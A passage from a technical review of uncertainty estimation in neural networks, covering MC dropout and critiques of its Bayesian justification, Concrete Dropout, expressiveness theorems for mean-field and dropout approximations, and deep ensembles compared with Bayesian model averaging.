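Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, then extended the predictions well beyond the end of the series. None reproduced the seasonal cycle outside the data. At a distant point, ordinary dropout confidently predicted zero, the average of the series after rescaling. MC dropout with ReLU units made an equally poor prediction but with a wide uncertainty band, which grew with distance. With tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, the band stayed bounded, and the plot shows it at eight standard deviations instead of two.

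Gal and Ghahramani attributed the difference between ReLU and tanh networks to their corresponding covariance functions. The shapes of the networks' outputs explain it more directly. Far from the data, each masked ReLU network's output is a straight line, and lines with different slopes move apart. Tanh units saturate, so the outputs and the spread between them stop changing. The widening band in the ReLU plot therefore depends partly on the choice of unit and does not show that the network has detected missing data. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani conceded that dropout uncertainty "is not calibrated" and can differ in scale between datasets. They suggested ranking a new input's uncertainty against the training inputs' uncertainties.

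The classification example used a small convolutional network and twelve images of a handwritten 1 at increasing rotations. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the softmax output for the middle images varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have given a confident wrong answer. This spread can flag a strange input, but the example is a single digit chosen for illustration.

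### Why the method spread

Gal's poster *What my deep model doesnt know* (2015) implements the method in a few lines of code that run the model repeatedly with dropout on, then take the mean and variance of the outputs. The method works with any network trained with dropout and needs no extra parameters or retraining. Averaging over dropout masks also made classifiers slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the error of the best of three published networks fell from 7.95% to 7.71%, and the other two improved by 0.16 and 0.05 points. Gal and Ghahramani also reported better scores than earlier variational methods on small regression datasets.

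Prediction takes more computation because it requires repeated forward passes through the network. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found ten enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes, and results with 50 or 500 did not differ significantly. Passes can run in parallel, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that devices with limited hardware may have to run them one after another. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) presents estimators that reduce the number of full passes needed.

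The theory behind the method also fits many existing networks only partly. The derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights, but image networks usually had it only before the last few layers, as did the network in the rotated-digit example. In such a network, only those last layers have a distribution over weights, and the other weights are fixed.

### The objective that was infinite

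Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found two faults in the theory, one of them in an argument Ghahramani had co-written. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of points, for example 0.9 on one column of weights and 0.1 on a column of zeros. A posterior from a Gaussian prior is continuous, so any single point has zero probability. The KL divergence between the two therefore has no finite value, whatever the weights, and training cannot minimize it.

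Gal and Ghahramani had avoided the problem by replacing each point with an extremely narrow Gaussian. By the formula for a single weight in the previous section, a standard deviation of $10^{-33}$ adds about 76 to the complexity cost of every weight. This is a very large amount, but it does not depend on $M$, so the gradients are unaffected. Gal's 2016 thesis instead used a prior that allows only the finitely many numbers a computer can store. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches give the same limit. After subtracting a constant that grows without limit, the KL divergence converges to the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, where the two densities are now of different kinds. They called this the *quasi-KL divergence*. For dropout, its gradients are the ones that Gal and Ghahramani had used, so the training procedure does minimize a definite quantity.

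Ordinary variational inference gives a lower bound on the probability of the data, which statisticians use to choose the settings of the prior. Quasi-KL gives no such bound, and Hron and colleagues suggest this is why users of dropout had to choose the length-scale by trial on held-out data. They left open whether minimizing quasi-KL brings $q$ close to the posterior in any useful sense.

The second fault is in Gaussian dropout, which multiplies signals by Gaussian noise instead of zeros and ones. Kingma and colleagues had interpreted it as Bayesian inference with a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, chosen so that the complexity penalty would not shrink the weights. This prior has infinite total probability near zero, and with the usual likelihoods it gives a posterior that cannot integrate to one. Cutting the prior off at both ends does not help. For a model with one weight and one observation,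 Hron and colleagues showed that the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the cut-offs widen. They concluded that Gaussian dropout is better understood as a penalized fit than as Bayesian inference.

### A posterior that the data barely shape

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, rejected the Bayesian reading of ordinary dropout as well. They fitted a curve made of ten fixed bumps of unknown height, a problem whose exact posterior is known. Dropout allows $2^{10}=1{,}024$ settings of the heights. None matched the true heights, so dropout gave the true model zero probability, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to $q$ was infinite, against 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian. This is a harsh test, because a thousand draws from the exact posterior would also fail it, as would a deep ensemble, though either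 might predict well.

Their stronger objection is that dropout puts points at weight settings that may not fit the data. With two weights, once training has settled on $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, the other three points must be $(\theta_1,0)$, $(0,\theta_2)$ and $(0,0)$. The distribution has several peaks even when the true posterior has only one. The probabilities of the points come from $p$, which the user normally sets by hand. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore describe dropout as a different model, in which each weight has an on–off switch with a fixed prior probability. Training finds a single best set of weight values, and prediction draws the switches from their prior without updating it on the data.

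Other researchers interpret MC dropout as an ensemble. Each mask selects a smaller network, these networks share weights, and the prediction is the average over a random sample of them. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged that earlier work had already described the averaging this way. This interpretation needs no prior or posterior, so it avoids the problems of the infinite KL and the misplaced peaks. But it gives no reason to expect the networks to disagree more where data are missing, and they may disagree too little because they share so many weights. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) lists the correlation between dropout samples as a limitation of the method's uncertainty estimates.

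*Bayesian Dropout* (Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt, 2015) gave an early alternative Bayesian justification. It derived dropout as the best possible inference under certain constraints, not as an approximation to a posterior. In its logistic regression tests, dropout helped more as the assumed model became less accurate.

### Replies, and a dropout rate learned from data

Gal answered some of these objections in advance in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis. One of his replies is that a *spike-and-slab* prior, which gives some weights a probability of being exactly zero, leads to an approximate posterior much like dropout. In that posterior, however, the data determine how often each column of weights drops out. Gal suggested that searching over dropout rates partly imitates this. Le Folgoc and colleagues also connect dropout with a prior favouring zeros, but they and Gal disagree about whether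 choosing one rate by search is enough to make the procedure approximate inference.

The dropout rate matters because a fixed one leaves too much spread when data are plentiful, an objection Ian Osband of Google DeepMind had raised in 2016. Gal's formulas for linear regression show the problem. For one weight with a standard Gaussian prior and $N$ measurements that average 1 and have noise variance 1, the exact posterior variance is $1/(N+1)$, or about 0.001 after 1,000 measurements. Dropout that keeps the weight with probability $p=0.9$ gives a value of about 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.09 after 1,000 measurements and after a million.

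Gal replied that $p$ is a parameter of $q$ and should be fitted to the data. He proved for linear regression that the best dropout rate goes to zero as data accumulate. In the one-weight example, though, it goes to zero much too fast. After ten measurements, minimizing his objective gives a dropout rate of about 1% and a variance of 0.009, a tenth of the exact 0.091. After 100 measurements, the rate is about $3\times10^{-22}$, leaving practically no uncertainty. Fitting the rate replaces excess uncertainty with overconfidence here because a single weight that is either on or off cannot represent a narrow range of values.

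In deep networks, the variational objective and the log-likelihood on test data do not always favor the same dropout rate. Gal compared the two in networks with four hidden layers, trained at several rates. When he set the precision at 20 or 50, they agreed on which rates were better. At a precision of 10, the objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the test log-likelihood was worse. One explanation he proposed was that the rate may be part of the model and not of the approximation, as Le Folgoc and colleagues later argued.

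Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made the rate trainable by gradient descent. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient with respect to the rate $r=1-p$, so they replaced it with a smooth substitute. For each unit the program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),\qquad t=0.1,$$

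then multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde z$. With $r=0.2$, a draw of $u=0.7$ gives $\tilde z\approx0.005$, which leaves the unit almost untouched, and $u=0.9$ gives 0.9997, which removes it. The complexity cost includes a term $-K\,\mathcal H(r)$, where $K$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $\mathcal H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$. This term pushes the rate towards 0.5 in large layers and counts for less as the data grow.

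The learned dropout rates fell with more data, as they should. On points scattered around a straight line, they were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic part of the uncertainty also shrank, and the model's estimate of the noise approached the true standard deviation of 1. On MNIST the method reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as dropout tuned by hand. In labelling the pixels of road scenes, it scored 67.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, against 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8 for no dropout, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The method gained almost no accuracy over tuning by hand. The larger benefit was avoiding repeated training runs, each of which could take days for a large vision model.

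### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout uncertainty grows where data are missing. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, leaving a gap in the middle. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process and of a Bayesian neural network fitted by long-run sampling grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout uncertainty band had nearly the same width everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts required several training runs, but it produced a band that widened where data were scarce, because the networks' predictions differed most there.

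Djupskås and colleagues used dropout networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and a fixed dropout rate of 0.15, while the Mauna Loa networks were far larger. Gal's chapter advises using networks with many more parameters than the data require, since larger networks can explain the data in more ways. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small networks than large ones, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more tests before anyone rejects the method. A second test, on a two-dimensional surface with 10,000 points and layers of 124 units, gave the same flat uncertainty.

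*An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025), on outlining brain tumours in scans, still counts MC dropout among the most widely adopted techniques, but cites evidence that it may not flag the regions where a model makes mistakes. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes it as a lightweight variational method rather than "a non-Bayesian alternative", and adds that even Concrete Dropout learns one dropout rate per layer, not a distribution for each weight. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) also accepts the variational reading, but says that dropout tends to underestimate the posterior variance and cannot represent a posterior with several peaks. This is compatible with Le Folgoc and colleagues' finding that every dropout posterior has several peaks,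 because one set of weights fixes the positions of those peaks, so they need not match the peaks of the true posterior.

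## Proofs and counterexamples about what the approximations can express

Djupskås and colleagues' flat uncertainty bands don't show whether a different network or better training would have helped. A proof can sometimes rule out both. The earliest such argument against dropout concerns the amount of data.

### Copying the data

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) corrected an error in the original derivation of Ian Osband's 2016 objection to a fixed dropout rate and stated a version of the objection as a lemma. If training with a fixed dropout rate minimizes the average loss over the data and the random masks, plus a penalty on the weights, then copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Copying does not change the average loss, so the best weights stay the same, and the masks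 do not depend on the data.

The one-weight model from the previous section shows how far this is from Bayes' rule. Suppose every measurement is 1. The exact posterior variance is 0.5 after one measurement and about 0.01 after 100. Dropout that keeps the weight's trained value $M$ with probability 0.9 has a variance of $0.09M^2$. With the regression loss from the previous section and weight decay $\lambda$, training gives $M=0.9/(0.9+2\lambda)$. For one measurement, Gal and Ghahramani's formula sets $\lambda=0.45$, so $M=0.5$ and the variance is 0.0225. With the same weight decay, the variance is still 0.0225 after 100 measurements.

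Osband and colleagues admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived". The lemma also holds the weight decay fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula requires the decay to fall in proportion to $1/N$. The table shows the effect of following the formula.

| Posterior variance of the weight | 1 measurement | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| Dropout, fixed weight decay | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
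| Dropout, weight decay proportional to $1/N$ | 0.0225 | 0.088 |

The dropout distribution now depends on the copies, and its mean moves from 0.45 to 0.89, closer to the measured value. But its variance roughly quadruples, while the exact variance falls to a fiftieth of its starting value. Weaker weight decay lets the weight grow, and dropout's noise grows with the weight.

Osband and colleagues' linear example has the same flaw without any copying. A network with $d$ units estimates the mean of some measurements, and dropout keeps each unit with probability $p$. The standard deviation of its predictions is $\sqrt{(1-p)/(dp)}$ times their mean, whatever the weight decay. With 100 units and $p=0.9$, the ratio is 3.3%, so measurements that average 5 give a standard deviation of about 0.17, however many measurements there are.

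Gal and colleagues accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem and call it a "degeneracy". A network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far and still fit the data. The lemma does not apply to Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate. However, Osband and colleagues note that nothing guarantees how quickly or how closely Concrete Dropout's uncertainty approaches the exact answer. A fitted rate can also make the network overconfident, as it did in the one-weight model.

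### Uncertainty between two clusters

A model's uncertainty should depend on where the data lie as well as how much there is. If the measurements lie in two clusters, a good model should be confident inside each cluster and unsure in the gap between them. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that mean-field networks were about as confident in the gap as at the data.

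They then looked for the same failure in standard regression datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by its value and held out the middle third for testing. On two of the datasets, energy and naval, mean-field networks did about as badly as ordinary networks, whose test log-likelihoods were dozens or hundreds of units worse than those of an older method, the linearized Laplace approximation. This method fits a Gaussian with full correlations around the trained weights and treats the network as linear in its weights near that point. Mean-field inference had been one of the two best methods on the usual random test sets, which did not reveal the problem because they rarely require a prediction in a gap.

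An approximation can fail because its family contains no good distribution, or because training chooses a bad one from a family that contains good ones. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that the first kind of failure occurs in fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For MC dropout, they showed that if dropout is not applied to the input units, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. The variance at any point on the line between two inputs is therefore at most the larger of the variances at those inputs.

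The proof is short. The weights into the hidden layer are fixed, and each output weight $w_i$ varies independently, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the total input to unit $i$, a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and $b$ is the output bias. Each term in the sum is flat on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such half-bowls can be low in the middle and high at the edges, but never the reverse.

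Correlated weights remove the restriction. One example is the network $f(x)=b+w_1\max(0,x)+w_2\max(0,-x)$, which has one input and two hidden units, with data at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. If $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent with variance 1, the output has variance 2 at both data points and 1 at $x=0$. If instead $w_1$ and $w_2$ always equal $-b$, every sampled function equals 0 at both data points and $b$ at $x=0$, so the variance is 0 at the data and 1 in the gap. Fitting the data well while staying uncertain in the gap requires changes in one weight to cancel changes in another, which independent weights cannot do.

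The theorem for mean-field Gaussians is weaker, because the weights into the hidden layer are also random. Let $r$ be a point on the line between inputs $p$ and $q$. If the line passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

The same bound holds on a line parallel to one input axis that crosses zero on that axis, provided $r$ is closer to the zero point than $p$ and $q$ are. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both $p$ and $q$, it can be at most 0.14 at $r$. Since the bound applies to every member of the family, changing the optimizer, prior or training objective cannot remove it.

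The theorems depend on the ReLU units, whose output keeps growing with distance. In a talk on their 2021 paper, *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues applied mean-field inference to a curve built from 21 fixed bumps of unknown height. The approximation was overconfident about the heights, yet its predictions were quite accurate, with appropriate uncertainty in the gap. A bump in the gap affects the curve only near its own position, so its height can stay uncertain without disturbing the fit elsewhere.

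The theorems count against the approximations only if the exact posterior is itself uncertain in the gap. This has to be checked, because exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance. Foong and colleagues therefore used mean-field inference and dropout to train networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. They compared the results with a long HMC run and with the Gaussian process that such a network becomes as its hidden layer grows infinitely wide, whose posterior has an exact formula. The two references agreed closely, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. The largest standard deviation anywhere in the plotted square was about 10.3 for the Gaussian process and 8.6 for HMC, but only 0.39 for mean-field inference and 1.19 for dropout.

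### What a second hidden layer makes possible

The impossibility does not hold for networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such a ReLU network, if wide enough, can match any continuous mean function $g(x)$ and any continuous non-negative variance function $h(x)$ as closely as desired on a bounded region. This holds for both mean-field Gaussians and MC dropout, again provided that dropout leaves the inputs intact. If it also drops inputs, networks of any depth can fail, because the variance cannot be small at two points whose means differ greatly.

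The mean-field construction puts almost all its randomness in one output weight, $\gamma$, drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The early layers, whose weights are nearly fixed, compute $g(x)$ in one unit and $\sqrt{h(x)}$ in another. The output layer combines them into $g(x)+\gamma\sqrt{h(x)}$, which has the required mean and variance. But a positive $\gamma$ raises the whole curve and a negative one lowers it, so a sampled function is never above $g$ at one input and below it at another. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input, but not how the errors at different inputs are related.

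In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) proved that mean-field networks with two hidden layers and unlimited width can approximate the full predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance, under mild conditions on that distribution. They also argued that depth can substitute for correlations between weights. In a linear network, the layers' weight matrices multiply into a single matrix whose entries can be correlated even when all the original weights are independent. Three layers are enough for this product to reproduce any matrix-Gaussian distribution.

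The model with two weights and one observation, from the section on variational inference, shows how this works. Its exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 2/3 and the pair a covariance of −1/3. Draw three independent numbers $u$, $v$ and $t$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and set the random parts of the weights to

$$\frac{u-v}{\sqrt3}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{v-t}{\sqrt3}.$$

A linear network with one extra layer can produce exactly those variances and that covariance if the extra layer's six weights are fixed and the three output weights are random.

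Variational training would be unlikely to choose this arrangement, because holding six weights to a standard deviation of 0.01 adds at least 24 to the complexity term of the objective. The plain mean-field solution ignores the correlation, yet its KL divergence from the exact posterior is only 0.14. The general proof by Farquhar and colleagues also needs small weight variances and possibly enormous width, both of which can make the variational objective much worse. They state that the proof does not show that variational inference will find the good approximation.

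### What training finds

Foong and colleagues tested this on the two clusters with networks of one to ten hidden layers, each 50 units wide. At 300 points along the line through both clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the matching Gaussian process by that of the trained network. A ratio of 1 means the two agree, and a higher ratio means the network is overconfident. HMC's ratio stayed close to 1 at the two depths where they ran it. Mean-field inference and dropout were somewhat underconfident at the clusters but often had ratios around 10 in the gap, and adding layers did not help.

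Poor optimization could explain this result, so they also fitted a network directly to a reference mean and variance that included the uncertainty in the gap, then continued training with the variational objective. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared. At least part of the fault in this case lies in the objective, because training with it replaced a predictive distribution that the network could represent with a worse one.

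Farquhar and colleagues replied that these tests used small networks and little data, the largest having 16 input variables and 55 training points. They also noted that the one-layer theorem weakens quickly as the number of input variables grows. In ten dimensions, it bounds the variance inside a box by the sum of the variances at its 1,024 corners, which allows plenty of uncertainty in the middle. For classifiers, the theorem limits the variance of each logit, not of the final decision. In their example, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units recovered some uncertainty in a gap, though less than HMC. That was a single run, and they had adjusted the balance between prior and data to get it, so it shows only that such a result is possible.

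Their broader evidence came from using HMC to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights. They fitted two Gaussians to one peak of each posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Ignoring the correlations lost a lot of information in shallow networks and much less in deeper ones. However, they started every HMC run from a mean-field solution, which may have steered the sampler towards peaks that suit independent weights. Other peaks could have stronger correlations.

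Farquhar and colleagues compared published ImageNet results for methods with and without correlated weights. A mean-field natural-gradient method, which has no correlations, reached 67.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.029, against 66.4% and 0.080 for a matrix-Gaussian method on the same type of network. Correlations did help SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. On one large network, they reduced its ECE from 0.046 to 0.020 with no change in accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues regard the differences as marginal, but an ECE more than twice as high matters to anyone who relies on the probabilities.

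Foong and colleagues answered that good benchmark scores are not evidence of accurate posterior inference, because a distribution unlike the posterior may still predict well. But their own work compares approximations with a trustworthy reference only in small networks. They ran HMC on networks with at most two hidden layers, since they could not be sure that it had converged in larger models.

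## Deep ensembles: the recipe and the explanations of why it works

Deep ensembles can predict well even though they were not designed to approximate the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used no prior over the weights and called the method non-Bayesian. They preferred to interpret MC dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights, which gave them a reason to test an ensemble of fully separate networks.

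### The recipe

Engineers already combined neural networks to raise accuracy in contests. To get good uncertainty as well, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start with the training loss, which should be a proper scoring rule. Most classifiers meet this condition already, because they minimize NLL. Regression networks usually output a single number and minimize its squared error, which gives no estimate of the noise. Each network therefore gets a second output, a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ beside the mean $\mu(x)$, and minimizes the NLL of a Gaussian:

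$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss (without the constant) is 2.00 for a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the typical squared error. The predicted variance can differ between inputs, whereas MC dropout uses one precision $\tau$ for all inputs.

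The next step is to train several such networks, five by default, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples. The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel. An older way to make ensemble members differ is the *bootstrap*, which gives each member $N$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the $N$ available. The chance that a given example is never drawn is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ as $N$ grows, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. The bootstrap suits models that always reach the same solution from the same data. Neural networks reach different solutions without it, and they usually benefit from more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made results worse in their experiments, so they trained every network on the full dataset.

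An optional step is adversarial training. For each example, the program finds the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. It moves every input value by 1% of its range in that direction and also trains on the altered example, with the same label. This is meant to smooth the predictions around the training data. Adversarial training helped on handwritten digits, but on house numbers its small benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

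A classification ensemble simply averages the members' probabilities. In regression the average is a mixture of Gaussians, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\mu_*^2.$$

Suppose three networks predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5. The combined mean is 2. The values of $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$ are 1.5, 4.5 and 9.5, which average 5.17, and subtracting $2^2$ leaves a combined variance of 1.17. The noise that each network predicts contributes 0.5 of this, and the disagreement between their means contributes 0.67. If all three had predicted a mean of 2, the combined variance would be 0.5.

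### What averaging guarantees

Part of the benefit follows from the loss function. NLL is a convex function of the probability given to the true label, so by Jensen's inequality the ensemble's NLL is at most the average of its members' NLLs. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, describes this guarantee as perhaps the most important property of deep ensembles. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) proved that the ensemble's NLL on any one input cannot be lower than the lowest NLL among its members on that input.

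The ensemble can still beat every member over a whole dataset. Suppose one network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.1 on another, and a second network does the reverse. The ensemble gives 0.5 both times, so its average NLL is 0.69, compared with 1.20 for each network. Two identical networks would gain nothing from averaging. The inequality also holds for the Brier score but not for ECE. Combining five IVON models improved the NLL on CIFAR-10 but made the ECE worse.

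The gain depends on disagreement between members, so Zaidi and colleagues also varied the networks' architectures. In one comparison of two ensembles of 30 networks, disagreement as a share of the members' average error rate was 94.6% with varied architectures and 76.7% with a single architecture. Ensembles with varied architectures could beat deep ensembles even when their members were weaker on average.

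### Different starts, different solutions

Training moves a network through a *loss landscape*, in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed that networks from different random starts end at solutions that make different predictions, while most approximate Bayesian methods sample around one solution. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then measured the angle between pairs of weight vectors and the fraction of test images that the two networks labelled differently. Snapshots from late in a single training run were similar on both measures, while networks from different starts had weight vectors almost at right angles and disagreed much more often.

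A poor network also disagrees with a good one simply because it makes more mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. They compared independent training runs with four ways of sampling around one trained network: moving in random directions, applying dropout, and drawing from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the last steps of training. These sampling methods could produce more disagreement only by losing accuracy. Independent runs gave networks that were both accurate and different, and their advantage over the sampling methods was larger on harder datasets. Even so, independently trained networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors were unrelated. By Fort and colleagues' formula, two networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would differ on about 19% of CIFAR-10 images.

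They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers, using five networks from each method. They then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the networks' predicted probabilities lie from their average.

| Where the five networks came from | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
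| Points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with some correlations between weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

When networks agree on an unusual input, they may all be confident about it, and averaging them does not reduce that confidence. Fort and colleagues used this to explain why ensembles had held up best under dataset shift. However, the methods in the table are stand-ins. For example, none of the Gaussians came from variational training, so the experiment does not show how far apart samples from Bayes by Backprop would be.

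In a separate test, the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples both contributed to the variation, but the starting weights mattered more. A sampling method that repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to visit several solutions in one run produced less varied networks than separate runs did.

Earlier work had found that curved paths of low loss connect the solutions, and Fort and colleagues confirmed that the predictions change along such a path even though the accuracy hardly does.

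Disagreement between ensemble members may matter less than this account suggests. Taiga Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matches its uncertainty estimates, as Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang recount in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025). On that evidence, ensembles give better uncertainty estimates mainly because they are more accurate. Consistent with this, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports that, for networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, an ensemble of networks of one size did about as well as a single network of the next size up.

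### Model averaging or model combination

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues based their "non-Bayesian" label on a distinction Minka drew in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002). Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated the data, and it gives weight to several only because the data have not yet shown which one. In Minka's example, a point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each circle is one hypothesis about the class, and an equal vote of the three is always right. As data accumulate, the Bayesian average shifts its weight to the single circle that fits best, and its accuracy falls.

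Even a tiny difference in accuracy can make the posterior concentrate on one hypothesis. Suppose two classification rules have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, and the likelihood treats each label as wrong with probability 0.2. After 100,000 examples the better rule has made about ten fewer errors, and each avoided error multiplies its odds by $0.8/0.2=4$, so its posterior odds are about a million to one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expected ensembles to do better than Bayesian averaging when no single network is the true model.

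Wilson and Izmailov accepted the distinction but classed deep ensembles as Bayesian. The members share one architecture and differ only because training reached different solutions that fit the data. They argued that as the data rule out more solutions, the members should converge on one answer, just as a posterior does. The dispute is therefore about whether the members' disagreement fades with more data.

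Their second argument is that the goal is an accurate estimate of the integral, the Bayesian model average, and that sampling faithfully from the posterior is only one way to get it. Averaging two weight settings that compute nearly the same function improves the estimate little over using one, even if both are highly probable. When only a few networks can be averaged, it is better to place them at solutions that compute different functions. Mean-field inference, by contrast, draws all its samples near one solution.

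Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a curve with one input and clustered data, using 200 HMC chains as a near-exact reference. The predictions of 50 independently trained networks resembled the reference, even in the gaps between clusters, where mean-field inference was far too confident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but adding samples barely changed the mean-field result. They also proposed MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of several trained networks and samples 20 networks from each Gaussian. MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble but needs more computation for prediction. It had a better NLL than deep ensembles on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images.

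### The missing link to the posterior

One small experiment cannot show that ensembles approximate the posterior in general, and theory gives reasons to doubt that they do. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) proved that if the loss has separate minima, each member of an idealized ensemble lands in a given minimum with a probability equal to the share of random starts that lead there. Suppose there are two equally wide minima, the total training loss is 3 units higher in one of them, and 80% of starts lead to that worse one. With a flat prior, the posterior gives the worse minimum a probability of about 5%. The ensemble puts about 80% of its members there, and adding members does not correct the mismatch. It also weights all members equally, however well they fit the data. Wild and colleagues concluded that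 the method is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using *empirical Bayes*, which chooses the prior from the data. They allowed any prior and picked one that makes the training data most probable. Such a prior must put all its probability on weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. Those settings fit equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of perfectly trained networks is one such distribution, so averaging its members is exact Bayesian averaging. Wild and colleagues had held the prior fixed, so the two results do not conflict.

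The theorem is too general to explain why ensembles work. A prior that puts all its probability on one perfectly trained network meets the same condition, so ordinary training is exact Bayesian averaging too. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede that their result does not identify which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty, and that these priors may be too strong, since updating on the data does not change them.

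### Variants built to close the gap

The model from the section on variational inference, with two weights and one noisy measurement of their sum, shows that an ensemble can miss some of the uncertainty. If each member starts from a random draw from the prior and is trained by gradient descent on squared error, every step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference $w_1-w_2$ therefore keeps its random starting value, while $w_1+w_2$ moves until it equals the measurement in every member, even though the measurement is noisy. With weight decay, the model has a single best solution and every member reaches it.

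*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes *anchored ensembles*, in which each member draws its own random point from the prior and the penalty pulls its weights towards that point instead of towards zero. Work on randomised priors shows that also adding fresh noise to each member's copy of the measurement gives exact posterior draws in a linear model.

| Method | Variance of $w_1+w_2$ | Variance of $w_1-w_2$ |
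|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.67 | 2 |
| Mean-field inference | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble, no weight decay | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble, weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.22 | 2 |
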